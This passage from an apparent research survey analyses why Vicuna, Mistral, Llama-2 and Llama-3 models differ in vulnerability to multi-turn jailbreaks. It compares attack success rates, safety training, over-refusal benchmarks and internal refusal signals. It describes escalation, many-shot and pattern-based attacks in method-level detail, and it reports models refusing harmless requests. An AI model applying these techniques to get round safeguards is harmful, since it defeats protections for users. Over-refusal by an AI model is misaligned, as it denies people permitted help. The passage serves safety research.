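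Ghost Attention could help against a multi-turn attack if the opening instruction is a safety prompt. As the attack draws the conversation away from its starting point, Llama-2-chat may keep following Meta's prompt where another model would stop. But Meta trained Ghost Attention with instructions about hobbies, languages and public figures, not refusals. Touvron and colleagues found that it also worked for an instruction outside the training set, to always answer in haiku, but keeping to a writing style is much easier than resisting a user who wants the instruction broken.

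Meta then compared the finished models with others on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, 623 of them multi-turn. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided. Multi-turn conversations produced more unsafe answers across the models, and Llama-2-chat compared especially well on them. Vicuna was among the models with the most violations. Meta ran this test before LMSYS released Vicuna v1.5, so it tested a version of Vicuna based on the original LLaMA. Meta also wrote both the prompts and the rating guidelines.

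Falcon, another model in the same comparison, did particularly well on single messages but much worse in conversations. Touvron and colleagues suggest that Falcon may have had no multi-turn examples in its supervised fine-tuning. They also attribute its good single-turn result largely to its short answers, which leave less room for harmful content. If they are right about the training, a model can learn to refuse single requests without learning to refuse the same requests at the end of a conversation.

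### Borrowed refusals in Vicuna

Vicuna learned to refuse by copying ChatGPT's replies in conversations that users had shared. The training pushed it to imitate ChatGPT's refusals, but also the replies in which a user had persuaded ChatGPT to comply. LMSYS removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples but had no other process for separating the two kinds of reply. It did not plan to release the conversations, so outsiders can't count how many there were of each kind.

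LMSYS also split long conversations to fit Vicuna's 2,048-token limit. If ChatGPT refused something late in a long conversation, Vicuna may have been trained on the refusal without the turns that led up to it. That would teach the model to recognise a harmful request but not a conversation heading towards one.

In the public demo, LMSYS used OpenAI's moderation tool to block inappropriate messages to Vicuna. The downloadable weights, which most attack papers test, don't include that filter. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Vicuna refused direct requests but often complied after a gradual approach, which fits its training.

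### Mistral's optional safety prompt

Mistral AI trained its first 7B Instruct model on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face. Jiang and colleagues used no proprietary data and describe no safety training stage. Zhou and colleagues also found no specific safety measures in Mistral AI's account of the training, but observed that the model can refuse direct harmful requests. It may have learned this from refusals in the public datasets.

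Mistral AI instead offered a system prompt instructing the model to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the company's test. It also correctly explained how to stop a Linux process, a harmless question that Llama-2-13b-chat had refused. The prompt lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for evaluating chatbots, from 6.84 to 6.58 out of 10. Meta's Llama-2 prompt lowered it to 6.38.

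Mistral-7B-Instruct can recognise harmful material when asked to. Jiang and colleagues had it sort prompts and answers from their own set of ordinary and adversarial examples into acceptable and unacceptable. Of the texts it labelled acceptable, 99.4% were acceptable. The model therefore seems to lack the habit of refusing, which safety training is meant to teach, more than the ability to spot harm.

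However, few of the published attacks targeted the version this record describes. The Mistral 7B paper dates from October 2023, before v0.2 and v0.3, and Mistral AI's short notes on those versions mention only technical changes. The 175 prompts were also direct requests, so they don't show whether the safety prompt would keep working throughout a conversation. Anyone who downloads the weights also has to add that prompt themselves.

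Other developers have retrained Mistral 7B, and jailbreaks succeed more often on some versions than on others. Wu and colleagues tested two of them, Zephyr and Dolphin, with the same 169 single-turn prompts they used on Mistral AI's own version, Mistral-7B-v0.3. The prompts succeeded in 35.2% of cases with Zephyr, 29.4% with Dolphin and 24.1% with Mistral AI's version. After optimisation against each model, the rates were 52.0%, 65.4% and 50.1%. Mistral AI's version was the most resistant of the three, and what a developer does after pretraining can shift the success rate by ten percentage points or more.

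### Llama-3 and the effort to refuse less

Touvron and colleagues had admitted that Llama-2's safety tuning sometimes went too far, and Meta's aims had changed by the time of Llama-3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta now tracked both the violation rate, which is how often the model gives an answer that breaks the safety rules, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it refuses harmless requests. The violation rate is not enough on its own, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on it but be useless.

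Meta's safety training data included adversarial prompts and borderline ones, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Meta used a higher proportion of borderline prompts in the most difficult risk areas. It also put both kinds into the preference data, where pairing a good answer with a bad one that was very different in meaning worked best. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety data, and Meta found it harder to keep their rates of both violations and false refusals low. The 8B model that attack papers usually test is the smallest in the Llama-3.1 release, while Meta's published safety comparisons focus on the 405B model.

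Meta trained the model specifically against many-shot attacks, in which the attacker fills a long context with made-up exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a new request. The training examples contained safe responses to such prompts. Meta reports that this effectively neutralised attacks with as many as 256 exchanges and had little or no effect on false refusals.

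Gradual escalation proved harder to deal with. Meta's red team found that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful outputs, and it lists "gradually escalating violation" among the attacks that kept working across versions of the model. Meta warns that the model can have difficulty recovering once it has produced harmful content, and that longer contexts will make this problem more common. Meta used red-team findings to improve the model, but its account describes a known weakness that it had not solved.

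### The four families under one attack

If safety training explains the differences, the four families should fall into the expected order under the same attack. Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, ran such a test on 12 models. They extended Yang and colleagues' adaptive attack so that each conversation follows one of five patterns: a lesson, a personal story, a hypothetical scenario, a search for information or a problem to solve. Each conversation could run to four turns, and the attacker model could try up to 20 times to improve it. They used 300 harmful requests, 30 in each of ten categories.

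The table gives the success rate of the pattern that worked best on each model and the share of requests on which at least one of the five patterns worked.

| Model | Best pattern | ASR, best pattern | ASR, any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Personal story | 95.33% | 100.00% |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | Problem to solve | 86.69% | 98.86% |
| Llama-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B | Hypothetical scenario | 76.21% | 97.59% |
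| Llama-2-7B | Hypothetical scenario | 66.33% | 89.67% |
| Llama-2-13B | Hypothetical scenario | 59.00% | 91.67% |

The order fits the training record well, apart from the positions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. Vicuna-13B-v1.5 and Llama-2-13B are the most useful pair to compare because they share a base model and size. They differ by almost 28 points (z of about 8). Mistral's lead over Vicuna is also too large for chance (z of about 3.7). The models differ much less in the last column, because five different patterns give five chances at each request.

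Vicuna-13B-v1.5 was also the attacker model, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the judge. Nihal and colleagues checked the judge by having GPT-4o classify 720 of the same outputs, and the two models agreed on 97.36% of them. It is unclear which newer Meta model they tested, because they call it Llama3-8b in the text and Llama3.1-8b in the results table.

Nihal and colleagues also compared the models' profiles, meaning which patterns worked best for which types of harm. Models from the same maker tended to have similar profiles. The correlation was above 0.9 for most pairs of Google's Gemini models and around 0.9 for OpenAI's GPT models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B also had similar profiles, which makes sense because Meta trained both on answers from the 70B model. Llama-3 was more vulnerable than either. The test included only one Mistral model and one Vicuna model, so it can't show whether models within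 those families have similar profiles.

Models from one maker would probably share a profile if the maker reused its safety data and methods. But they also tend to share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, and Nihal and colleagues credit the similarity to both architecture and training. Vicuna v1.5 helps separate the two because it has Meta's base model but not Meta's safety training. Problem solving worked best against Vicuna, while hypothetical scenarios worked best against all three Llama models, which suggests that the later training shapes the profile. This is only a hint, because on a smaller set of 50 requests, problem solving also worked well against Llama-2-13B. It succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 30% for the lesson pattern. Problem solving succeeded 80% of the time against Vicuna on that set.

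### Cisco's comparison of eight makers

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco argue in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* for a broader version of the view, that a laboratory's priorities determine how well its models resist multi-turn attacks. They tested one open-weight model from each of eight makers. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts. For the multi-turn test, they defined 96 harmful goals and pursued each with five adaptive strategies, including gradual escalation, role play and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. These conversations averaged five to ten turns.

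| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.11% with single prompts to 64.21% in conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Single-turn results are also a poor predictor of multi-turn results. Llama-3.3 and Gemma have similar rates on single prompts, at 16.70% and 15.33%, but differ by 61 percentage points in conversations.

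Chang and colleagues infer that the gap depends on what each laboratory wanted from its model. They class Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, as focused on capabilities, and Google as focused on safety, quoting the companies' own documents as evidence. Meta says it puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", Mistral AI says Large-2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and Google describes "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma.

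Some of the wider pattern supports this view. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral AI reportedly don't address safety in their technical reports, and multi-turn jailbreaks succeed against their models 80% to 93% of the time. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, the maker of Phi-4, mention steps against malicious retraining, and the success rates for their models are between 26% and 54%. Meta also mentions such steps, but Llama-3.3 has a high rate, like the first group.

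Meta's result is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the view. Its safety work is far better documented than Mistral AI's, but its model did only about five points better on single prompts and six points better in conversations. Calling Meta "capability-focused" ignores most of its safety work, though it would make the result fit the view. The label is partly accurate, since Meta expects developers to add protection around the model. In Meta's own English tests of the 405B model, screening both inputs and outputs with Llama Guard 3 cut violations by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals.

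The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only one model per maker, so it can't separate the effect of a laboratory's priorities from that of anything else peculiar to the model. Sizes range from 1 billion parameters for Gemma to hundreds of billions for DeepSeek, and a very small model may fail to produce a usable harmful answer for reasons unrelated to safety training. GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge possible false positives and negatives. They report 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 goals with five strategies already make 480, so 499 is probably the number per model.

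Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI security products. The researchers ran the tests with one of these products, and the paper recommends that companies buy this kind of protection. The single-turn prompts came from a proprietary database, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly. None of this makes the measured rates wrong, and the large rise in multi-turn success agrees with other work. The inference about laboratories' priorities is much less secure, because the researchers already knew the scores when they read the documents.

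### Why newer safety training did not make Llama-3 harder to attack

The main objection to this view comes from Meta's own models. Llama-3 had newer safety training than Llama-2, and Meta knew more about jailbreaks by then, yet Llama-3 did no better in Cheng and colleagues' test. The difference in that test could have been chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Nihal and colleagues' result, in which their attack succeeded on 76% of requests with Llama-3 and 66% with Llama-2-7B (a z-score of about 2.7). They suspect that Meta's changes opened new ways to attack the model.

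Defenders of the view can reply that newer safety training doesn't necessarily train a model to refuse more. Meta trained Llama-3 on borderline examples so that it would stop refusing harmless requests that look suspicious. The opening questions of a multi-turn attack are requests of this kind, so a model trained this way will answer more of them, which keeps the attack going. On this account, Llama-2 resists better because Meta made it too cautious, and the order of the models still follows how strongly their makers trained them to refuse.

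Cheng and colleagues' set-up may also have favoured Llama-2. Both models ran with Meta's safety prompt, and Meta had used Ghost Attention to train Llama-2-chat to keep following an opening instruction. This is speculation, since nobody has run that test on both models with and without the prompt.

The reply is plausible, but it changes the claim. The amount of safety training no longer decides the matter, and what counts is which conversations the training covered and how the maker balanced refusals against helpfulness. Nihal and colleagues give a version of this idea in symbols. Let P be the set of conversation patterns that appear in a model's pretraining data and S the set that appears in its safety data. The patterns open to attack are then

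gap = { p : p ∈ P and p ∉ S }

or everything the model has learned to take part in but not to refuse in. They assume that safety data consists mostly of direct requests, which leaves the gap large. They did not inspect any maker's data, and the assumption is too strong for Llama-2, whose red teams used extended dialogues.

Meta's experience with Llama-3.1 gives this view some support. Meta trained against many-shot attacks and reports that they largely stopped working, while gradual escalation kept working across versions of the same model. This difference would be expected if safety training covered many-shot attacks better than gradual escalation. However, Meta used internal tests that outsiders can't reproduce, and escalation may be harder to train against.

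A claim about the coverage and balance of safety training is also easier to fit to any result after the fact. If a heavily trained model fails, someone can always say that its training missed something. A stricter test would be to predict the order of the models from their training data before attacking them, but only Meta has published enough detail to try this. Alternatively, a researcher could add escalating conversations to one model's safety data, change nothing else, and see whether the attacks stop working.

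## The view that models which follow a conversation better are easier to lead

A multi-turn attack works only if the target model answers the opening questions, keeps track of the subject and connects the last request with what came before. A model that loses track of the subject gives an irrelevant reply, and one that refuses the second question never gets to the last request. On this view, ability and helpfulness both make a model more vulnerable, and a model may resist multi-turn attacks partly because it is worse at conversation.

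Cheng and colleagues attribute the eight-point gap between Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B in their test to Llama-3 better understanding the context built up by the opening questions. They do not test this explanation. The gap could also be due to chance, and it halves to four points when success is judged by a list of refusal phrases instead of by human readers.

Their other experiments do show that the target needs relevant context. They tried 15 difficult requests twice each on Llama-2-13b. With no opening questions, a rephrased request succeeded 20% of the time. One opening question raised the rate to 73%, two to 88% and three to 90%. With four it fell to 83%, perhaps because the answers had become too long for the model's context window. Two random questions on other subjects did not help, and the plain request then succeeded 7% of the time and a rephrased one 13%. Getting the model into the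 habit of saying yes is therefore not enough. But the target was a Llama-2 model, supposedly the kind that understands less well, and it followed the conversation well enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time with two or three opening questions.

The ability to follow a conversation also can't explain the largest differences between the four families. Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat share a base model, so they should follow a conversation about equally well, yet attacks succeed far more often on Vicuna. Llama-3's base model was trained on more than seven times as much text as theirs. If this ability were decisive, Llama-3 should be easier to lead than Vicuna, but in Cheng and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded on it much less often. The view is more plausible if it attributes susceptibility to a model's willingness to help.

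### Refusing the harmless questions on the way

A related claim is that Llama-2 resists multi-turn jailbreaks partly because it refuses so many requests, including some of the harmless questions an attack opens with. This claim also supports the safety-training view.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured how broadly several models refuse. They wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 harmful questions for contrast. They labelled every answer by hand, using "partial refusal" for answers that mix refusal with help, such as by objecting to the question and then answering it.

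| Model | System prompt | Harmless questions refused (fully + partly) | Harmful questions refused (fully + partly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Meta's original | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | None | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | None | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

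With Meta's prompt, Llama-2 at least partly refused about 60% of harmless questions, up from about 30% without it. The effect was particularly strong for definitions and history, which multi-turn attacks often start with. Llama-2 fully refused 10 of 25 requests for a definition and 8 of 25 questions about historical events with the prompt, compared with one of each without it. Meta dropped the prompt after Röttger and colleagues and others criticised it. Cheng and colleagues still used it, which may have helped Llama-2 in their test.

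These refusals may offer little protection against a careful attacker. Röttger and colleagues think the models react to single words, so that a model learns to refuse at "killing" if the word appeared mostly in harmful examples during safety training. An attacker who keeps such words out of the opening questions would avoid many of these refusals. An attacker can also rephrase a question after a refusal, so a model that refuses broadly may make the attacker send more messages without stopping the attack.

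Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, tested more models with harder questions. They had Mixtral rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and three other models voted on which results were safe. The hardest set contains about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models. Refusal rates on this set are therefore much higher than a user would see in practice, and only the differences between models are informative. Cui and colleagues used no system prompt.

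| Release | Smallest model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 87.4% (7B) | 96.0% |
| Llama-3 | 69.3% (8B) | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 31.0% (8B) | 3.0% |

Each Llama release refused fewer harmless prompts than the one before, as Meta intended. Llama-3-70b was one of the three models that voted on which prompts were safe, which may make its result look slightly better. Three of Mistral AI's hosted models refused between 9.7% and 13.9% of the harmless prompts, but they are not the 7B model that attack papers use. Neither benchmark included Vicuna. In a later test with easier prompts, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Llama-3.3 refused 5.4% of 340 safe prompts.

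### How closely over-refusal and resistance go together

Cui and colleagues also sent 600 harmful prompts to the same 32 models and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's place in one ranking and its place in the other. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Cui and colleagues found 0.89, so the models that refused the most harmful prompts were mostly those that refused the most harmless ones.

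The trade-off varies by model, though. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral AI's large model refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

The harmful prompts in this comparison were also direct requests, and resisting those is a different skill from resisting an attack spread over a conversation. In Röttger and colleagues' test, GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of harmful questions, the same share as Llama-2 without a system prompt, and refused far fewer harmless ones. Yet Cheng and colleagues' multi-turn attack succeeded far more often on GPT-4 than on Llama-2. This fits the companion claim, although the two papers used different sizes of Llama-2. But GPT-4 is also much more capable than Llama-2, so greater understanding would explain the result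 just as well.

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are more closely matched, and comparing them gives weaker evidence that over-refusal protects a model. Over-refusal fell by more than half from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1. If it gave much protection, multi-turn attacks should have become clearly more successful. In Weng and colleagues' tests, ActorAttack's success rate was only three or four points higher on Llama-3.1, though the rate for their weakened Foot-In-The-Door attack rose by 16 points. Broad refusal probably helps against some attacks, but a large change in it can barely affect the success rate of others.

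### Larger and smaller models in one family

If models that follow a conversation better are easier to lead, the larger model in a family should be easier to lead than the smaller one. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. They ran each of four multi-turn attacks with both a smaller and a larger Mistral AI model as the attacker, making eight set-ups. In each set-up, they made five separate runs per request and sent the target at most 20 messages per run.

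On HarmBench requests, the 70B model had a higher success rate than the 8B model in all eight set-ups, averaging 14.0% against 6.7%. On a second collection, the 70B model's rate was higher in five set-ups, lower in two and tied in one, averaging 33.3% against 23.3%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 90 HarmBench requests but only 15 in the second collection, where a single request changes the rate by almost seven points.

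The 16 comparisons reuse the same requests and the same two targets, so they are far from independent. Still, all eight HarmBench gaps are in the same direction, and three of them individually pass the 1.96 threshold. With only one run per request, the 70B model had the higher rate in 11 of the 16 comparisons and the lower rate in two. The pattern is weaker for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After five runs, GPT-4o, the larger model, had the higher rate in nine comparisons, the lower rate in three and the same rate in four.

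This is the best support for the view from within one of the four families. But Llama-3-70B, the larger and more able model, also refuses less often. It refused 37.7% of Cui and colleagues' harmless prompts, compared with 69.3% for the 8B model, so it would answer more of the opening questions. Novikova and colleagues' results don't show whether its greater ability or its lower refusal rate mattered.

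Llama-2 offers a partial check because its over-refusal increases with size, from 87.4% at 7B to 91.0% at 13B. If willingness matters more than ability, the 13B model should be slightly harder to lead. In Nihal and colleagues' test, the best conversation pattern did succeed less often against the 13B model, by seven percentage points. This is only weak evidence for willingness, because the difference falls just short of significance (z of about 1.9) and reverses when success with any of the five patterns counts.

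In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at size across a much wider range of models. They tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, one of which was asking the question directly. The only multi-turn method was Crescendo, which escalates gradually.

Model size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (ρ = 0.11). Wang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge. Models with higher MMLU scores were much better at refusing direct requests (ρ = −0.71 between MMLU score and success rate) but more vulnerable to Crescendo (ρ = 0.54). Both correlations remained significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

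The Crescendo result supports this view. Wang and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded on only 1% and 9% of questions against two of the weaker models, both MobiLlama. These models are not safe, since asking directly succeeded on 53% and 64%. Wang and colleagues also had another model rate how relevant each reply was to the harmful goal. The model families that resisted complex attacks best gave the least relevant replies, because they had failed to follow what the attacker wanted.

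Above a fairly low level, however, extra ability seems to make models only slightly easier to lead. In Wang and colleagues' results, Crescendo succeeded on 47% of questions with Llama-3.2-1B and 49% with Llama-3.2-3B, a difference of one question. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the rate rose from 30% at 0.6B to 39% at both 1.7B and 4B, and to 46% at 14B. It was 44% even for Gemma-3-1B, whose low score in Cisco's study might look like a lack of ability. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and also found that size had little effect within a family.

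A multi-turn attack probably requires a model with some minimum ability to follow a conversation, since a model that can't follow one at all is hard to lead through it. The Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models are all likely to be above that minimum, because they have at least 7 billion parameters and multi-turn attacks can succeed on most requests even with Llama-2. If so, ability would explain little of the difference in their susceptibility. Novikova and colleagues' results are the main reason to doubt this.

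### Understanding, willingness and knowledge

The view can run together three things: understanding the conversation, being willing to help along the way, and knowing enough to give a harmful answer. Splitting the success rate into steps makes it easier to keep them apart:

ASR = w × c × k

Here w is the share of conversations in which the target answers every opening question, c is the share of those in which it then attempts the final request, and k is the share of those attempts that are good enough for the judge to count. Willingness affects both w and c, understanding affects c, and knowledge affects k.

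A small difference in w would be enough to explain Llama-3's higher score in Cheng and colleagues' test. Suppose c and k are the same for both models. The success rates were 0.52 for Llama-2 and 0.60 for Llama-3, a ratio of 0.87, so Llama-2 would need to get through the opening questions 13% less often. Because there were two opening questions, Llama-2 would only need to be 7% less likely to answer each one (0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.87) to produce the whole gap, without any difference in understanding. Counting the opening questions each model refused would show whether this happened.

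Cheng and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to separating willingness (w) from the other factors. They put opening questions and Mixtral's answers in front of the final request, then gave the whole text to Llama-2-13b. The attack succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 88% when the answers came from Llama-2-13b itself. They attribute the difference to Llama-2 sometimes having refused when producing its own answers. The higher success rate with Mixtral's answers supports willingness as a factor, but with 15 requests tried twice each, the difference is only about two attempts out of 30.

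Wang and colleagues' survey includes some models released both before and after preference training, which can make a model more likely to comply. For MiniCPM-2B, this training raised the success rate of direct requests from 19% to 46%, but Crescendo's success rate was 47% both before and after. In two other pairs of models, Crescendo's success rate rose by about 11 points after the training in one pair and fell by about 11 points in the other. A general tendency to comply therefore doesn't reliably make a small model easier to lead. Susceptibility may depend instead on a narrower tendency to answer harmless questions about a sensitive subject.

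Understanding could also protect a model. Refusing at the right moment requires recognising where the conversation is heading, which takes at least as much understanding as continuing it. Wang and colleagues' correlation for direct requests fits this, since the more able models recognised and refused more of them. Crescendo had the opposite result, perhaps because the models had been trained to refuse harmful requests but not harmful conversations. If so, better understanding is a weakness only when combined with that kind of training.

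Knowledge is the least likely explanation for the gap between Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat, because nearly all of both models' knowledge comes from the same pretraining. It matters more for very small models. Wang and colleagues found that some of these, such as TinyLlama, repeated the same generic phrases in answer to harmful questions, and the judge still counted the answers as harmful. A judge that checks only whether the model complied can therefore miss limited knowledge (a low k).

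A cleaner test would give every target the same recorded conversation, with the opening questions already answered by some other model, and measure only the response to the final request. If Llama-3 no longer complied more often than Llama-2, early refusals would explain the original difference. If it still did, researchers could repeat the conversation with a harmless subject, such as the card trick, and end with a question that makes sense only in light of the earlier turns. Cheng and colleagues' explanation would gain support if Llama-2 answered this question wrongly more often than Llama-3. If both models answered it equally well, Llama-2 must have understood the harmful conversation too and refused anyway. To check for differences in knowledge, researchers could retrain both models not to refuse, put the harmful requests to them directly and grade the accuracy of the answers.

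## The view that the difference lies in how refusal is computed inside the model

A model can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway, as Mistral-7B often does without a safety prompt. Some researchers therefore look inside the models for the step that turns recognition into refusal. On this view, models differ in how strongly the internal signal that triggers refusal depends on the subject of the whole conversation. If it depends strongly, the signal rises as the subject becomes harmful, even if the earlier messages looked innocent. Otherwise, a gradual approach keeps the signal weak even when the user makes the forbidden request.

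### Measuring the signal

A language model processes text in layers. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B each have 32 layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers that represents the token in the context of the text before it. In Llama-3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so researchers treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Texts that the model handles in similar ways tend to lie close together in this space.

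To find the signal, they run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token position. They then average each set and subtract:

d = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The result d is a direction in the space, pointing from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compute a direction in this way. The projection of a new activation h on it gives a score:

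s(h) = (h · d) / ‖d‖

Here h · d is the sum of the products from multiplying the two lists number by number, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. A high score means the activation lies far along the harmful direction.

Two dimensions are enough to show how a conversation could slip past such a signal. Suppose the average activation is (5, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then d is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the two averages score 7 and 2. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score passes the midpoint, 4.5. The card-trick conversation might then go like this:

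| Message | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The history of stage magic | (1.0, 2.5) | 2.3 |
| A performer the model mentioned | (1.5, 3.0) | 3.0 |
| That performer's card tricks | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.5 |
| How the forbidden trick works | (3.0, 3.0) | 4.2 |
| The same request with no conversation before it | (4.5, 5.0) | 6.6 |

No message raises the score by more than 0.7, and the last one stays below the 4.5 threshold, so the model explains a trick it would have refused to explain if asked directly. In another model with the same averages, the final request might be at (4.0, 3.5) after the same conversation, which scores 5.3, so the model refuses. On this view, differences of this kind explain the gaps between Vicuna, Mistral and the Llama models. Real models have no such sharp threshold, and the score depends on which layer and token the researcher picks.

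### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In such a test, the model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B by examining harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused.

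At the last token of the user's message, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. On Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Zhao and colleagues also added each direction to the models' activations while asking whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The refusal direction generally left it at "No", as if it produced refusing words without changing the model's judgement of harm. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the activations, because it shows that changing the signal changes what the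 model does.

Two measurements by Zhao and colleagues distinguish Llama-2 from Llama-3. When they left out the markers after the user's message, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2 and from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3, so Llama-3 seems to rely more on those markers to start a refusal. The refusal signal also became strong in early layers of Llama-3 but only in later layers of Llama-2, which the researchers suspect is because Llama-2 is less capable. It is hard to predict susceptibility to multi-turn attacks from either finding, because the markers stay in place during an ordinary attack and it is unclear whether a signal that forms late is easier or harder to suppress.

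Some single-turn jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well, so the model no longer represented the request as harmful. If multi-turn attacks also differ in which signals they lower, a model could resist some of them but not others.

### The families compared on single messages

This view needs evidence that the four families differ internally. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared eight 7B chat models, including Llama-2-chat, Vicuna v1.5 and the first two Mistral versions, to find out why safety prompts work. A safety prompt might help a model recognise harmful requests, or it might make the model more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful.

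They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs built on the same verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recycling, so that wording and length would reveal little about which questions were harmful. They then took the activation of the last input token at the top layer and reduced it to the two dimensions in which the activations varied most. Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones, and adding a prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. Three different prompts all moved the activations in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses.

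The table shows how the models behaved, based on 20 sampled answers to each question.

| Model | Harmful questions answered: no prompt | Harmful questions answered: Meta's prompt | Harmless questions refused: no prompt | Harmless questions refused: Meta's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
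| Mistral v0.2 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Mistral v0.2 went from answering 27% of the harmful questions to answering none, with no change to its weights. It could evidently already refuse them but needed something to trigger the refusals. Mistral AI's safety prompt was less effective on v0.1, which still answered 31% of these questions, although the prompt had worked every time in the company's own test.

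Zheng and colleagues then tuned a prompt numerically to push harmful requests further towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Tuning Meta's prompt this way cut compliance with AdvBench requests from 10.3% to 1.4%, which suggests that the direction they had found influences refusal. A safety prompt might also offset some of the drift in a long conversation, which would be one way system prompts affect measured success rates. But their experiments cover only single messages, so this remains untested.

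Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared all four families in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They trained simple classifiers on the activations at each layer to tell malicious requests from normal ones. After the first few layers, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate on every family, and about as accurate on the base models as on the chat models. The ability to recognize harmful requests therefore seems to come from pretraining.

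The families differed in the middle layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues converted each activation there into the five tokens the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped at that layer. In chat models, harmful requests often led to negative or apologetic words in these layers, which later layers turned into the opening of a refusal. Base models showed no link between harmful requests and such words, so the link must come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

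They measured how regular the link was. For N requests, let f(t) be the number of requests for which token t is among the five likeliest, and let T be the five tokens with the highest counts. The consistency of a layer is then

C = (1/5) × Σ f(t)/N, summed over the tokens in T

If the same five tokens came up for every request, C would be 1. The table gives C for direct harmful requests, averaged over eight middle layers, next to the success rates of direct requests and of three single-turn jailbreak methods.

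| Model | Consistency | ASR, direct requests | ASR, single-turn jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.54 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
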